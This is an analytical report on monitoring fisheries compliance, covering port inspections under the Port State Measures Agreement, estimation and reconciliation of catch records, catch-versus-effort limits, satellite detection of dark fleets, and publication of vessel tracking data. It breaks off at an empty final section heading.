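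The WCPFC received 413 port inspection reports in 2025, about three times the number of high-seas boardings that year. It had received 205 from April to December 2024, according to its *Annual Report on Port Inspections and Implementation Standards for Port State Measures* (2026). Almost all the reports arrive automatically through GIES, so the increase may be due to wider use of the system as well as more inspections. From 2012 to 2025, only five investigations that began with port inspections involved port denial.

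The commission also has its own rule on port controls, under which 11 members and associated territories have designated ports. The Marshall Islands is not among them, although it is a party to the FAO agreement and its port of Majuro is one of the busiest for tuna.

### Who will do the work?

Parties rated their own ports' capacity to carry out inspections at an average of 3.92 out of 5, but Qiyue describes shortages of inspectors, equipment and money in many developing countries. About two-thirds of the parties to which the question applied had received outside help with the agreement, nearly all of them from FAO.

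FAO's own resources are also under strain. Before the parties met in Manta, Ecuador, in April 2025, FAO's *Recommendations of the Working Groups and Other Considerations* (2025) proposed a task force to study how much staff and money the agreement needs, including for its secretariat, meetings and GIES. The parties adopted terms of reference for the task force, according to FAO's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Agreement* (2026). They also agreed that each country should name a coordinator in GIES. Nine years after the agreement took effect, the parties were still deciding how to judge whether it works, and they supported using simple indicators.

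### Did strict ports push vessels elsewhere?

If one port becomes stricter, an owner can follow the rules, use a laxer port or stay at sea. Researchers have looked for these responses mainly by tracking port visits with AIS. None of the studies below measured how much illegally caught fish came ashore, so they cannot show whether the agreement reduced that amount. Pew, which campaigns for the agreement, paid for or commissioned these studies.

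*Any Port in a Storm* (Hosch, Soule and colleagues, 2019) used 2017 data to score 140 port states from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on their risk of receiving illegal, unreported and unregulated catch. The score combined internal risk, which covered matters such as corruption and compliance with the rules of regional fisheries management organisations, and external risk, which covered the kinds of foreign vessel that visited. Parties to the Port State Measures Agreement scored 2.12 on internal risk and non-parties 2.28, after membership itself was removed from the score. On external risk, parties scored 2.45 and non-parties 2.52.

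These differences are statistically significant but small, and the agreement had been in force for only about a year. Hosch and colleagues acknowledge that joining may be correlated with better port controls without causing them. They also found a slight tendency for countries with lower internal risk to attract less risky vessels, but chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong about 27 percent of the time.

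*IUU safe havens or PSMA ports* (Hosch, Miller and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 2020 data and concluded that higher-risk fleets were diverting to countries outside the agreement. The 2020 data are weak evidence of diversion, because the pandemic had closed or restricted many ports that year, including Majuro. More countries had also joined the agreement since 2017, and if these were the safer ones, the average risk among the countries still outside would rise even if no vessel changed port.

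A third round used 2023 data. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves, Reducing Opportunities for Illegally Caught Fish* (2026) reports that risk fell among non-parties too, but high-risk vessels still tended to visit countries with weak rules or enforcement. The global score fell about 6 percent, from 2.40 in 2017 to 2.25, which Pew takes as a sign that the agreement is working.

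Part of that fall is built into the index, because membership counts for 2 of the 16 weighting points in the internal score. If joining moves a country from 5 to 1 on that indicator, its internal score falls by:

4 × 2/16 = 0.5

The overall score is the average of the internal and external scores, so it falls by 0.25 even if the country's inspectors change nothing. The 2023 paper also notes that none of the internal indicators directly measures how well a country keeps out high-risk vessels or monitors them in port.

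In *Port State Measures Before and After Study*, Souter, Lowe and colleagues (2023) compared foreign vessels' use of six ports before and after controls changed, and asked local experts to help explain the differences.

| Port | Change in controls | What happened | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majuro, Marshall Islands | New port procedures in 2017 | Slightly fewer foreign vessels | Fishing moved with the El Niño cycle |
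| Bangkok, Thailand | Advance requests and risk checks in 2016 | Little change in visits, longer waits at anchor | Steady demand from tuna processors |
| Chimbote and Callao, Peru | VMS rule for squid vessels in 2020 | Chinese squid vessels abandoned Chimbote, and squid vessels' visits to Callao fell sharply | The VMS rule |
| Montevideo, Uruguay | Consistent controls from 2017 | Fewer Chinese squid vessels | Lower catches and commercial decisions |
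| Walvis Bay, Namibia | Joined the agreement in 2017 | Fewer trawlers, more longliners | Refusals of suspect trawlers, less trawling in Namibian waters and a separate national policy |

For most of these ports, location and business mattered more than the new controls. This should reassure governments that fear losing trade, but it does not show that the controls stopped illegal catch. Uruguay inspected few vessels and refused none during the study period, so captains there had little reason to change their behaviour.

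Peru is the clearest case of a rule driving vessels away. The Chinese vessels that had used Chimbote kept fishing in the same areas. Some stayed at sea for several seasons, and others returned to China more often. South Korea's squid fleet moved to the Atlantic. Owners may have wanted to hide illegal fishing, or only to keep their fishing grounds secret. The pandemic also began in 2020, but it does not easily explain why no Chinese squid vessel visited Chimbote in 2021 or 2022.

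Peru's rule may still have improved behaviour at sea. In 2021, other analysts found fewer Chinese squid vessels with irregular AIS signals, and the fleet seemed to stay away from the EEZs of Peru and Ecuador. But local businesses lost work because of the rule, and longer voyages raised concerns about the treatment of crews. Chimbote had mainly provided maintenance and other services, so its case is weak evidence of where vessels would take their fish if a landing port became stricter.

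### Ports with weak controls

Countries that have joined the agreement do not always direct foreign vessels to ports with inspectors. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Despite progress illegal catch continues to reach the market* (2023) reports that in 2020 only 54 percent of visits by non-EU vessels to the 18 EU countries studied were to designated ports. In Belgium, only 2 of 147 visits were. Japan's share was below 40 percent, while Ghana and Seychelles reached 100 percent. Developing countries may reach high shares more easily because they have fewer places to unload. The figures include visits for any purpose, so some vessels at other ports may not have landed fish.

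An owner who finds a lax port may be able to send the fish onward by container. The agreement exempts container ships that carry only fish already landed elsewhere, unless there are clear grounds to suspect them of supporting IUU fishing. In the 2024 questionnaire, only 56 percent of parties had a procedure for checking whether fish on a container ship had been landed before. Customs officers elsewhere would need reliable catch documents to trace such fish to a vessel.

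The largest gap concerns vessels that return to their own country. Foreign vessels made only 2.65 percent of the port visits that researchers identified in 2023, according to the 2026 Pew brief. That figure probably understates foreign vessels' share of the fish landed, because small domestic boats make many short trips, but domestic landings need checking too. When a vessel lands fish in its own country, the port state is also the flag state, so the vessel's own government is again responsible for inspecting it.

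The agreement requires parties to apply equally effective measures to their own vessels, and 90 percent of those that answered the questionnaire said they did. Pew thinks countries have largely neglected this duty. China's accession will test whether parties meet it, because China has the world's ten busiest fishing ports and Chinese vessels made more than 99 percent of the visits to them in 2023. Accession will change little at those ports unless Chinese officials also inspect Chinese vessels. If they inspect returning distant-water vessels as strictly as foreign ones and share the reports, other governments could compare the landings with what those vessels reported at sea.

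## Working out how much was caught

Port inspectors can weigh the fish from one vessel, but a national quota covers every vessel flying the country's flag, including those that land where nobody weighs the catch. To check the total, officials have to estimate it from the amount of fishing or reconstruct it from several sets of records.

### From vessels to tonnes

A longline fleet's catch of one species is the product of five quantities:

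catch = vessels × days fished per vessel × hooks per day × fish per hook × weight per fish

Suppose 30 longliners each fish for 200 days, set 3,000 hooks a day and catch 0.5 bigeye per 100 hooks, and the fish average 40 kilograms. The fleet sets 18 million hooks and catches 90,000 fish:

30 × 200 × 3,000 × 0.005 × 40 kg = 3,600 tonnes

VMS gives the number of vessels and, fairly reliably, the days each one fished. A vessel's track also gives a rough idea of how long its line was. It doesn't show how closely the crew spaced the hooks, how many hooks caught fish, or what the fish weighed.

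If the true catch rate could be 20 percent above or below the estimate, the catch could be anywhere from 2,880 to 4,320 tonnes. A fleet with a quota of 3,600 tonnes could therefore exceed it by a fifth and report exactly 3,600, and the report would still be consistent with its tracks. Recording positions every minute instead of every four hours would not narrow the range, because the error is in the catch rate. If the number of hooks and the average weight could each also be wrong by 10 percent, the range would widen to between 2,333 and 5,227 tonnes.

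An error of 20 percent is optimistic for some fleets. In the eastern Pacific test by Griffiths and colleagues, one fleet's estimates were less than half of its reported bigeye catch. Estimating catch is difficult partly because two longliners can set the same number of hooks in the same water and catch mostly different species, depending on how their crews set the lines. To catch swordfish, crews usually fish at night, less than 150 metres down, with 2 to 12 hooks between floats. For bigeye and albacore, they usually fish by day at 200 to 400 metres, with 20 to 32 hooks between floats.

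Catch per unit of effort is the amount of fish caught per hook, set or day. It works best as a measure of fish numbers when vessels are alike. *Variability of Suitable Habitat of Western Winter-Spring Cohort for Neon Flying Squid* used tonnes per fishing day to track squid numbers in the northwest Pacific from 1998 to 2010. The Chinese vessels in that fishery had almost identical engines and fishing power, and they caught only squid.

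Those catch rates came from the crews' logbooks, so they carry over any underreporting. If every crew leaves a fifth of its catch out of the logbook, the catch rate will be a fifth too low, and multiplying it by the number of fishing days will give the same false total the crews reported. Anyone checking a quota needs a rate from observers, cameras or a similar fleet.

Tracking can still expose large lies about how much was caught. Suppose one of the longliners spends two days in a zone and its captain reports catching 120 tonnes of bigeye there. That would be 3,000 fish on 6,000 hooks, or 100 times the fleet's usual rate. The captain almost certainly caught most of the fish somewhere else. But an overshoot of 10 or 20 percent can be spread across a whole fleet without making any vessel's catch rate implausible, and for a valuable stock it may be worth millions of dollars.

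### When position is enough

The catch rate doesn't matter in a closed area, because a crew that sets a line there has broken the rule however much it catches. Checking a limit on fishing days requires only the first two quantities in the equation, and VMS measures both well.

The WCPFC's audits fit this argument closely. Most of its purse-seine limits are set in fishing days. WCPFC's *Available Data for Verifying Compliance in the Compliance Monitoring Scheme* (2025) explains that the Pacific Community counts these days from logbooks and checks them against VMS and observer records, and that the secretariat considers the result independently verified. For most catch limits, though, the secretariat has to rely on what members report about their own fleets. The 2026 edition notes that the main findings have been the same in all four editions.

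In five EEZs, those of Australia, French Polynesia, Indonesia, New Caledonia and New Zealand, the purse-seine limit is a weight of fish. If position data show no purse-seine fishing there all year, the secretariat can confirm that the fleet stayed within the limit. If there was any fishing, the secretariat has to accept the member's catch figure, because position data can't show how many tonnes were caught.

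Limits on the number of vessels should be just as easy to check, but the rules often make this harder. Members usually report how many vessels fall under a limit without naming them, so the secretariat can't look up those vessels in its VMS records. In 2023 some members suggested marking the relevant vessels in the commission's register, but the commission took no decision.

Other limits apply only to vessels "actively fishing for" a species, and members have disagreed about what that means. For South Pacific albacore, they agreed to count a vessel if albacore makes up more than half of its yearly catch of the main target species south of 20 degrees South. This limit on vessels therefore depends on catch reports again. A longliner that catches 51 tonnes of albacore and 49 tonnes of the other main target species in a year counts toward the limit, but it would not count if its captain recorded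 two tonnes of the albacore as yellowfin.

### Choosing between catch limits and effort limits

Governments that cannot verify how many tonnes of fish were caught can limit fishing effort instead. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement do this through their vessel day scheme, selling fleets a capped number of purse-seine fishing days. The crew then has no catch quota to protect, so it has less reason to hide fish or throw them back. An owner can still gain by persuading officials that a vessel was only passing through on a day when it fished, but the vessel's track and an observer's record are good evidence against that.

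An effort limit also adjusts somewhat when the stock shrinks, because the same number of days should produce a smaller catch. A fixed catch limit lets the fleet keep taking the same tonnage until managers notice the decline. But the catch from a day's fishing can vary widely, and a limit on days doesn't steer crews away from scarce species. The WCPFC therefore also restricts fishing around FADs, where purse seiners catch small bigeye along with skipjack.

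The most serious weakness is effort creep, the gradual rise in how much a vessel can catch in a day. Crews acquire better sonar, faster winches and buoys that report how many fish are under a FAD. If these improvements raise a fleet's fishing power by 3 percent a year, after ten years it will be:

1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34 times as high

The fleet could then catch 34 percent more from the same stock in the same number of days. To cancel this out, managers would have to cut the number of days by about 26 percent. Effort creep can also hide a decline. If the stock shrank by 26 percent over those ten years, the catch per day would stay the same, and managers who relied on it would think the stock was stable. Vessel tracks would look normal throughout. The 3 percent is only an illustration, but effort creep is a current concern for managers, and WCPFC (2026) lists an updated study of it among the papers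 for its September compliance meeting.

Members of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) chose an effort limit for squid because they could not agree on the science for a catch limit. According to Mongabay's *Modest controls put on freewheeling squid fleet at South Pacific fisheries meeting* (2026), the number of vessels fishing for jumbo flying squid on the South Pacific high seas grew from 14 in 2000 to 531 in 2024, of which 528 were Chinese. Squid catches fell from more than 1 million tonnes in 2014 to 601,000 in 2024. SPRFMO's scientists had failed for a fifth year to agree on how to assess the stock. NOAA Fisheries' *U.S. Leads the Way to Strengthen Monitoring and Control of Fishing* (2026) attributes the lack of an assessment to scarce data and the nature of the fishery.

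Peru and Ecuador proposed a precautionary catch limit, according to SeafoodSource's *SPRFMO members decry lack of progress on giant squid fishery management*. SPRFMO's *Proposal to amend CMM18 Squid* would have given each distant-water vessel its own catch limit. Members adopted neither, and in March 2026 they instead cut the maximum number of vessels by 15 percent, from 766 to 651. The United States and New Zealand had argued for this cut in a separate proposal, SPRFMO's *Proposal to amend CMM 18 Squid*, citing the falling catch and low catch per unit of effort.

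| Fleet | Maximum vessels | Maximum total gross tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| China | 570 | 548,097 |
| South Korea | 43 | 38,907 |
| Taiwan | 38 | 38,674 |
| Total | 651 | 625,678 |

SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure on the Management of the Jumbo Flying Squid* (2026) sets these limits. The limit on gross tonnage, a measure of ship size, stops owners from replacing small vessels with much larger ones, which is one form of effort creep. Owners can still fish for more days or install better lamps and jigging machines, which haul in the lines. The measure also exempts other types of gear and lets six developing coastal states, including Peru and Chile, expand their fleets without restriction.

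Officials can check the vessel limit with little more than a register and VMS. But the limit is still 120 vessels above the number that fished in 2024, and Dave Gershman of Pew told Mongabay that it was unlikely to reduce fishing. Members will review it in 2027. A limit low enough to constrain fishing would be just as easy to check, so the current one is weak because members negotiated too high a number, not because they chose to limit fishing effort rather than catch.

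### The squid catch off North Korea

The best-known attempt to turn satellite detections into tonnes concerns a different squid stock. Park and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating Dark Fishing Fleets in North Korea*, combined AIS with radar, optical and night-light images to count vessels from China fishing in North Korean waters. They identified more than 900 in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. Bad weather and gaps in the images probably made most of the counts too low, so they used the highest count in each half-month. Their results largely matched the South Korean Coast Guard's counts.

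The vessels' positions alone showed that something illegal was happening. Vessels without approval from both China and North Korea were fishing illegally. If either government had approved, it was violating United Nations sanctions, which ban buying fishing rights from North Korea. China's government said it supported the sanctions.

The researchers then estimated that the vessels caught about 101,300 tonnes of squid in 2017 and 62,800 tonnes in 2018, worth $446 million in total. They assumed catch rates similar to those of smaller vessels in nearby waters. Satellites did not measure this rate, and the coast guard's counts could not confirm it. A rate 50 percent higher would put the 2017 catch at about 152,000 tonnes without changing the satellite images.

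The assumed catch may well be too low. The Chinese fleet used brighter lamps than South Korea allows its own squid boats, and many of its vessels were pair trawlers, which tow one large net between them. But hundreds of vessels working the same ground may each catch less. The study's estimate that the fleet caught about as much squid as Japan and South Korea combined is therefore much less certain than its count of vessels.

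Catch rates also change from year to year. The estimated catch fell by 38 percent between 2017 and 2018, while the number of vessels fell by only about a fifth. Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis* says an exceptional heat wave affected the 2018 catch. Using the same method, it estimated that roughly 700 vessels caught about 53,000 tonnes in 2020, with about half the usual number of vessels present in the peak months.

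### Comparing the records

A checker who has more than tracks can compare records of the same fish made at different points between the sea and the buyer. This is called reconciliation. Every fish that a crew catches should end up in one of a few places:

catch = discards + fish used on board + transfers at sea + landings + increase in fish on board

If the two sides differ by more than measurement error, at least one of the records is wrong or missing. Knowing which records disagree gives a clue about what happened.

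| Comparison | Mismatch | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logbook and track | Catch reported from a zone the vessel did not fish | The captain is charging fish to another area's quota | Wrong time zone or a typing error |
| Logbook and observer or video count | More fish seen than logged | The crew is leaving fish out | Counting errors |
| Logbook and landings plus transfers | More fish delivered than logged | The crew under-reported its catch | Fish left from the last trip |
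| Logbook and landings plus transfers | Fewer fish delivered than logged | Dumping or an unreported transfer | Fish still on board |
| The two vessels' transfer declarations | Different weights or species | One captain is misreporting | Different ways of estimating weight |
| Catch documents and exports | More fish exported than documented | Sellers are mixing in undocumented fish | Re-exports or old stock |
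| National catch report and foreign import records | More fish imported than caught | The country under-reported its catch | Wrong conversion from processed weight |

The time-zone problem in the first row is real. The WCPFC's secretariat enters transfer reports in the local time of its office in Pohnpei, while members who enter their own may use their local time or universal time, so a transfer close to midnight can have two dates.

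Converting weights is a larger source of error. WCPFC reports that longliners mostly transfer albacore whole, but bigeye and yellowfin without their gills, guts and sometimes tails. Suppose a country reports a bigeye catch of 3,600 tonnes, and importers record buying 3,400 tonnes of its gutted bigeye. If processing removes 15 percent of the weight, those fish weighed 4,000 tonnes whole. If it removes 10 percent, they weighed 3,778 tonnes. Both figures exceed the reported catch, so the conversion doesn't explain the gap, although frozen fish from the previous year might.

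Comparing records works only if they come from different people. The WCPFC's secretariat audits a longline catch limit by comparing a member's annual report with published catch tables, but the Pacific Community compiles those tables from data that the same member sent. A government that consistently under-reports will therefore pass. Similarly, the secretariat found no differences between members' annual reports on transfers for 2024 and the declarations it had received. This shows that the records agreed, but nobody weighed the fish for either one.

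Even imperfect records can help identify what to investigate. Longliners' reported transfers of bigeye on the high seas rose from 18,156 tonnes in 2023 to 21,051 in 2024, while the estimated longline catch fell from 53,402 tonnes to 45,394. The share of the catch transferred at sea therefore rose from 34 to 46 percent. Crews may have used carriers more and ports less, some of the catch may be missing from the reports, or more of the transferred fish may have come from the eastern Pacific, which the catch estimate excludes. The provisional share for 2025 is back at 33 percent, which makes a lasting change in fishing practice less likely. The secretariat can't determine the cause without landing records.

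A mismatch may also come from late paperwork. ICCAT (2025) lists nine governments that declared catches of tropical tuna in their annual data for 2024 but sent none of the required quarterly reports. Senegal alone declared 38,783 tonnes. These governments disclosed the catch themselves, so this is poor evidence of hidden fishing, but without quarterly reports nobody could warn them during the year that a limit was close. Missing reports from countries outside the organization are harder to interpret. ICCAT (2025) notes that several non-members known to have caught tuna in the past sent no data for 2024, but they may still have caught some that year.

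Trade records are useful because buyers and customs officers keep them for their own reasons. In 2006, reviewers found more southern bluefin tuna in Japanese market records than the reported catches could explain, which suggested that catches had exceeded the quota for many years.

### Catch documents

A catch documentation scheme makes these comparisons part of the trade. The captain or owner declares the species, weight and place of capture, and the flag state validates the document, which accompanies the fish through every transfer, landing, processing step and export. Countries in the scheme refuse fish without a document, so smuggled fish are harder to sell. Officials can also add up the weights on the documents to check that no dealer sells more fish than it bought, after allowing for weight lost in processing. Such schemes exist for southern bluefin, Atlantic bluefin and toothfish.

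The WCPFC set up a working group in 2012 to design a scheme for bigeye, yellowfin, skipjack and South Pacific albacore. The group last met in 2016 and never produced a working system for tropical tuna. In August 2026 the secretariat urged members to revive the idea in electronic form, arguing that it would provide independent evidence on catch limits that now rest almost entirely on members' own reports.

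Catch documents alone are not independent evidence, because they start from the captain's own declaration. If a crew under-reports its catch and the flag state validates the figure, every later document can agree with the false one. Independent evidence comes from the people who weigh the fish at landing or on arrival at a factory. A documentation scheme also misses fish that never enter the trade it covers, such as discards and, under some rules, fish sold domestically.

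Pacific bluefin is likely to be the first stock covered. Members committed in late 2025 to adopt a scheme for it the following year, according to Ligaiula. Ligaiula (2026) also reports in *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna* that the WCPFC and the IATTC will use the same procedure to manage the stock from January 2027. Since vessels catch this stock on both sides of the ocean, documents that both organizations accept would make it easier to add up the total catch.

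### Discards and misnamed species

Discards are the hardest part of the balance to check, because fish that a crew throws back and doesn't log appear in no later record. Officials can estimate discards by multiplying the rate in observed or filmed sets by the fleet's total effort, but this brings in the same errors as before.

Discards can also distort the average weight. Suppose a crew catches 80 bigeye of 45 kilograms and 20 of 20 kilograms, a total of 4,000 kilograms. It throws the small ones back dead and lands the rest. The port weight of 3,600 kilograms misses a tenth of the catch. A video reviewer who counts all 100 fish and multiplies by the average weight in port gets 4,500 kilograms, which is 12.5 percent too high. To get the right answer, the reviewer has to measure the discarded fish on the video or at least count them separately.

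Catch recorded under the wrong species can pass these comparisons too. Suppose a fleet with a bigeye quota of 1,000 tonnes catches 1,200 tonnes of bigeye and 2,000 of yellowfin, but records 1,000 and 2,200. The logbooks, transfers and landings all add up to 3,200 tonnes, so officials will find the extra bigeye only if someone identifies the fish. Small bigeye and yellowfin look alike, especially when frozen, so some of these errors are honest mistakes. Port sampling and DNA tests can separate the two, and sales records can help when buyers pay more for bigeye.

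Some reports don't name the species. In 2024, longliners' transfer declarations listed 1,423 tonnes of fish from national waters as just "other", compared with 2,080 tonnes of bigeye from the same waters. Much of this "other" fish may have been cheap bycatch. The amount listed this way fell to 523 tonnes in 2025, but officials still can't count any of it against a particular species' limit.

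## Published tracking data and outside investigators

Governments hold most of the records that checkers need to compare and usually keep them confidential. Since 2017, some have published tracking data for their fishing vessels. Researchers, campaigners and journalists use this data, along with AIS and satellite images, to look for violations that officials have missed or ignored.

### Which countries publish VMS data

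Most published VMS data appears on the map of Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that Google and two environmental groups, Oceana and SkyTruth, launched in 2016. The map at first relied on AIS, so it missed vessels that carried only VMS. In June 2017, Indonesia became the first country to share its VMS data. Peru followed in October 2018 with at least 1,300 vessels, according to Oceana's *Spotlight on the Seas*. Global Fishing Watch's *Our work in Peru* now puts Peru's total at nearly 2,000.

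The dates in the table come from Global Fishing Watch's *Transparency*. The details come mainly from the same organization's *VMS Data Sources*, a guide to what each government supplies, and *Version 4 of data pipeline now includes AIS, VMS, object detection*, which describes the data as of February 2026.

| Country | First published | State of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | June 2017 | No new positions since 3 July 2020 |
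| Peru | October 2018 | Continuing, with vessels' names and gear |
| Panama | October 2019 | Continuing for the international fleet; domestic fleet added in 2026 |
| Chile | March 2020 | Continuing, without vessels' names |
| Ecuador | October 2021 | Continuing; about five hours of each day missing until May 2025 |
| Brazil | November 2021 | Continuing |
| Costa Rica | January 2022 | Still listed as publishing |
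| Belize | March 2022 | Positions continue, but not estimates of fishing |
| Norway | March 2023 | Still listed as publishing |
| Papua New Guinea | June 2023 | Continuing; late data for seven vessels |

Mexico took a different route and put its VMS records on a government website in March 2021.

Governments published tracking data for different reasons. *Indonesia's Decision to Share Data of Vessel Monitoring System* argues that Indonesia wanted to be recognized internationally as a leader on fisheries transparency. Chile hoped to monitor foreign fleets and limit the spread of disease in its salmon farms, according to Mongabay's *Chile pledges to make its fishing vessel tracking data public* (2019). Panama began its reforms after the European Union formally warned it twice over illegal fishing. In June 2026 it agreed to publish aggregated data for about 200 domestic trawlers and longliners,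 according to Espinoza Miralles's *At Our Ocean Conference, Panama charts a new course in fisheries transparency*. The map already showed 350 vessels from Panama's international fleet.

Indonesia is the clearest case of a country that stopped sharing its tracking data. Coca (2022), in *Global Fishing Watch set out to achieve transparency*, reports that Indonesia ended its partnership with Global Fishing Watch after its 2019 elections, but gives no official reason. In its guide, Global Fishing Watch mentions efforts to extend the agreement and says that nobody may use the Indonesian data without the fisheries ministry's approval, so the government kept control even of tracks it had already shared. Chile's data release is probably more secure because a law requires it.

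Belize still publishes its tracking data, but the data has become much less useful because the government stopped providing vessel types. The type is now missing for about 92 percent of Belize's vessels. Global Fishing Watch needs it to estimate whether a vessel is fishing, so it withdrew its estimates for Belize in 2026.

Other governments have promised to share tracking data but have no recorded release. Oceana counts Benin and the Marshall Islands among the countries that have shared VMS data, but Global Fishing Watch's timeline lists only commitments the two countries made in 2022. They may have given Global Fishing Watch data that it has not published. In June 2026, 16 governments endorsed the Mombasa Declaration, which Global Fishing Watch describes as a commitment to improve access to information on vessel ownership, licensing and fishing activity.

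Published VMS data still covers far fewer vessels than AIS. Kroodsma, Bantock and colleagues estimate in *Public vessel tracking in global fisheries* (2025) that the public could track more than 110,000 fishing vessels in 2024, about 10,000 of them by VMS. Together these made up just over a quarter of the world's fishing vessels longer than 12 metres.

### Arguments over release

The main argument for publishing is that it lets outsiders check the flag state as well as the fleet. If a vessel repeatedly enters a closed area and its government does nothing, a newspaper or a neighbouring country can ask why. Other governments get the tracks without negotiating a data-sharing agreement. Supporters also expect publication to deter crews. Goenaryo, the director of monitoring at Indonesia's fisheries ministry, argued in 2017 that people would refrain from illegal fishing because "all eyes are now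 watching".

The strongest opposition to publishing tracking data comes from fishers. Mongabay's *Indonesia's decision to share vessel tracking data ill-advised, some say* (2017) quotes Marthin Hadiwinata of a traditional fishers' union, who feared that vessels would rush to where the map showed the most boats and deplete those grounds. If he was right, publication could harm fish stocks even when every vessel followed the rules. Alan Koropitan, an oceanographer, worried that foreign companies would exploit the data.

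Orofino, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges for improving fisheries management through greater transparency*, write that fishing companies fear outsiders will misread tracks and make unfounded accusations. Small-scale fishers in one study preferred tracking systems in which they or the government owned the data. Publishing a vessel's position can also help pirates. Governments have generally collected VMS data on the understanding that it is confidential, so they may have to change their legal rules before releasing it.

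Most governments that publish tracking data have therefore chosen a compromise. Global Fishing Watch's *Data Availability* lists a 72-hour delay for VMS data, which users can download for only some countries. A vessel can travel hundreds of miles in three days, so the delay makes it hard for a pirate or competitor to find a particular vessel. The delay does less to hide a fishing ground that stays productive for weeks.

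Governments can also withhold vessels' names from the published data. An outsider can use the map to report a particular Peruvian vessel, but in Chile the public sees only a vessel's flag, its fleet and the dates of its first and last transmissions. Indonesia also let only the authorities see vessels' identities.

A third option is to blur the positions, for example by grouping them into squares three nautical miles across. This does more damage to checks on closed areas, because if a boundary runs through the middle of a square, a vessel fishing legally a mile outside the closed area looks the same as one fishing illegally a mile inside. Orofino and colleagues note that coarse data can also make fishing seem more widespread than it is.

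Exact positions released late are more useful for checking past compliance than blurred positions released immediately. Even if the data came out a few months late, an outsider could still find that a vessel had entered a closed area. Officials who need to send a patrol already have the live data.

### Has publication improved compliance?

Orofino and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there was too little evidence to measure the benefits or costs of public tracking. Their questions for future research included whether crews change their behaviour when tracked. Global Fishing Watch helped to fund the paper, and one co-author had been a trustee there, so the paper is unlikely to understate the benefits.

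Google cites research that foreign fishing in Indonesian waters fell by more than 90 percent and total fishing by 25 percent, and credits the combination of policy and data. But the VMS data Indonesia published mainly covered its own fleet, so publication is a poor explanation for the drop in foreign fishing. Indonesia had also banned foreign-made vessels and blown up poachers' boats.

In 2019, a US Coast Guard patrol of the North Pacific used Global Fishing Watch's analysis of AIS data to help choose which vessels to board. It boarded 45 vessels and found 68 violations. Orofino and colleagues report these as increases of 344 and 867 percent over 2018, which implies about 10 boardings and 7 violations that year. Much of the rise in violations therefore came from boarding more vessels. Violations per boarding also roughly doubled, from 0.7 to 1.5, and better targeting may explain some of this.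 But the 2018 rate rests on only about ten boardings, and different inspectors can report very different numbers of violations on similar vessels.

There is better evidence against the fear that crews would switch off AIS once outsiders used it to watch them. Kroodsma and colleagues found no widespread increase in disabling as public tracking grew. Most of that growth came from vessels that were required or encouraged to use AIS, though some crews adopted it voluntarily.

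Countries began publishing their tracking data at different times, so researchers could test the effect of publication more directly. They could use radar to count vessels in closed waters before and after each country's release, and compare the change with that in similar countries that had not published. Radar would also detect vessels whose crews responded by switching off their transmitters.

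### Who investigates, and with what

Outside investigators tend to specialize. Trygg Mat Tracking (TMT), a Norwegian nonprofit, compiles records of vessels' identities and histories, which Global Fishing Watch now includes in its tools. C4ADS, a research group in Washington, traces the companies behind vessels. The Environmental Justice Foundation, based in London, interviews crew members, and Oceana analyses tracks to support its campaigns. The Outlaw Ocean Project, a newsroom, sends reporters to sea. Sea Shepherd, known for pursuing the toothfish-poaching ship *Thunder*, provides ships for government patrols.

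Outside investigators need different kinds of evidence because each helps establish a different fact. Suppose a longliner's AIS signal stops beside a closed area and resumes three days later. A fault could explain the gap. A former crew member then describes hauling lines inside the area on those dates, and a port photograph shows the vessel with the gear the crew member described. Company records identify the person who profits from the vessel, and that person may also own the carrier that collected its fish.

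The witness might have a grudge over unpaid wages, and the photograph does not show where the vessel fished. The account becomes more credible if the witness's dates match the vessel's track, but the match adds much less if investigators showed the witness the track first.

Ownership records matter because punishing one vessel may leave its owner free to use another. *Who owns reefer vessels?* argues that vessel data alone often doesn't show where governments could apply pressure, so it adds ownership data for refrigerated carriers. Panama announced in 2025 that all vessels under its flag must disclose their ultimate beneficial owner, the person who really controls the vessel. If officials check that the declarations are true, investigators should no longer have to trace that person through layers of companies.

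### Three cases from lead to outcome

The best-documented recent example comes from Chile's Patagonian toothfish fishery. Global Fishing Watch's *Message from the CEO* reports that the organization's analysts identified 43 vessels that might have fished before the 2024 season opened. Chile's fisheries agency issued 21 fines. In later checks, all the vessels the analysts monitored appeared to comply with the closure.

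This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of publishing tracking data. Crews may have changed their behaviour because of the fines, and might have done the same if the agency had found the violations itself. Chile's public map does not name vessels, so the case depended on data that ordinary users could not see. It is therefore stronger evidence for giving a capable outside analyst access than for publishing tracks to everyone. Judging by the number of fines, many of the 43 leads probably did not end in a penalty. Global Fishing Watch does not explain why or include the owners' replies.

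In Panama, the coast guard intercepted suspicious vessels in the Coiba Ridge protected area in early 2025. Global Fishing Watch then analysed their VMS records for the fisheries and environmental authorities, and its reports served as primary evidence in enforcement proceedings. A partnership called the Joint Analytical Cell also supported an investigation of 14 longliners, which led to fines totalling thousands of dollars. The fines were small for a commercial fleet and may not have removed the profit from fishing there.

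In 2019, Indonesia seized the *MV Nika*, a vessel wanted in several jurisdictions. Coca cites this seizure and the 2017 capture of a Chinese vessel in the Timor Sea as examples of what Global Fishing Watch's information helped Indonesia achieve. Global Fishing Watch's *Our work in Panama* also lists the *Nika* among the cases its reports for Panama supported, and credits Indonesia and Interpol as partners. With so many agencies involved, it is hard to tell how much the outside analysis contributed.

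Global Fishing Watch says that its analysts completed more than 40,000 vessel reviews in 2025 and contributed to more than 400 sanctions or penalties. Many of the reviews were probably routine, so the ratio of about 1 percent does not measure how often its suspicions were right. The figures also do not show how many of the violations officials would have caught without its help.

These cases led to action because a government wanted the help. Orofino and colleagues describe an Oceana report on illegal fishing in the Mediterranean that members of the region's fisheries commission discussed at two meetings, but Oceana received no information on whether the vessels faced fines or other penalties. Governments have no legal duty to act on such reports or to tell outside investigators what they found.

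Chile has begun to give outsiders a more formal role. In September 2025 it authorized residents of the Juan Fernández Islands to monitor the protected areas there with Global Fishing Watch's technology and to file formal complaints.

### What the evidence can support

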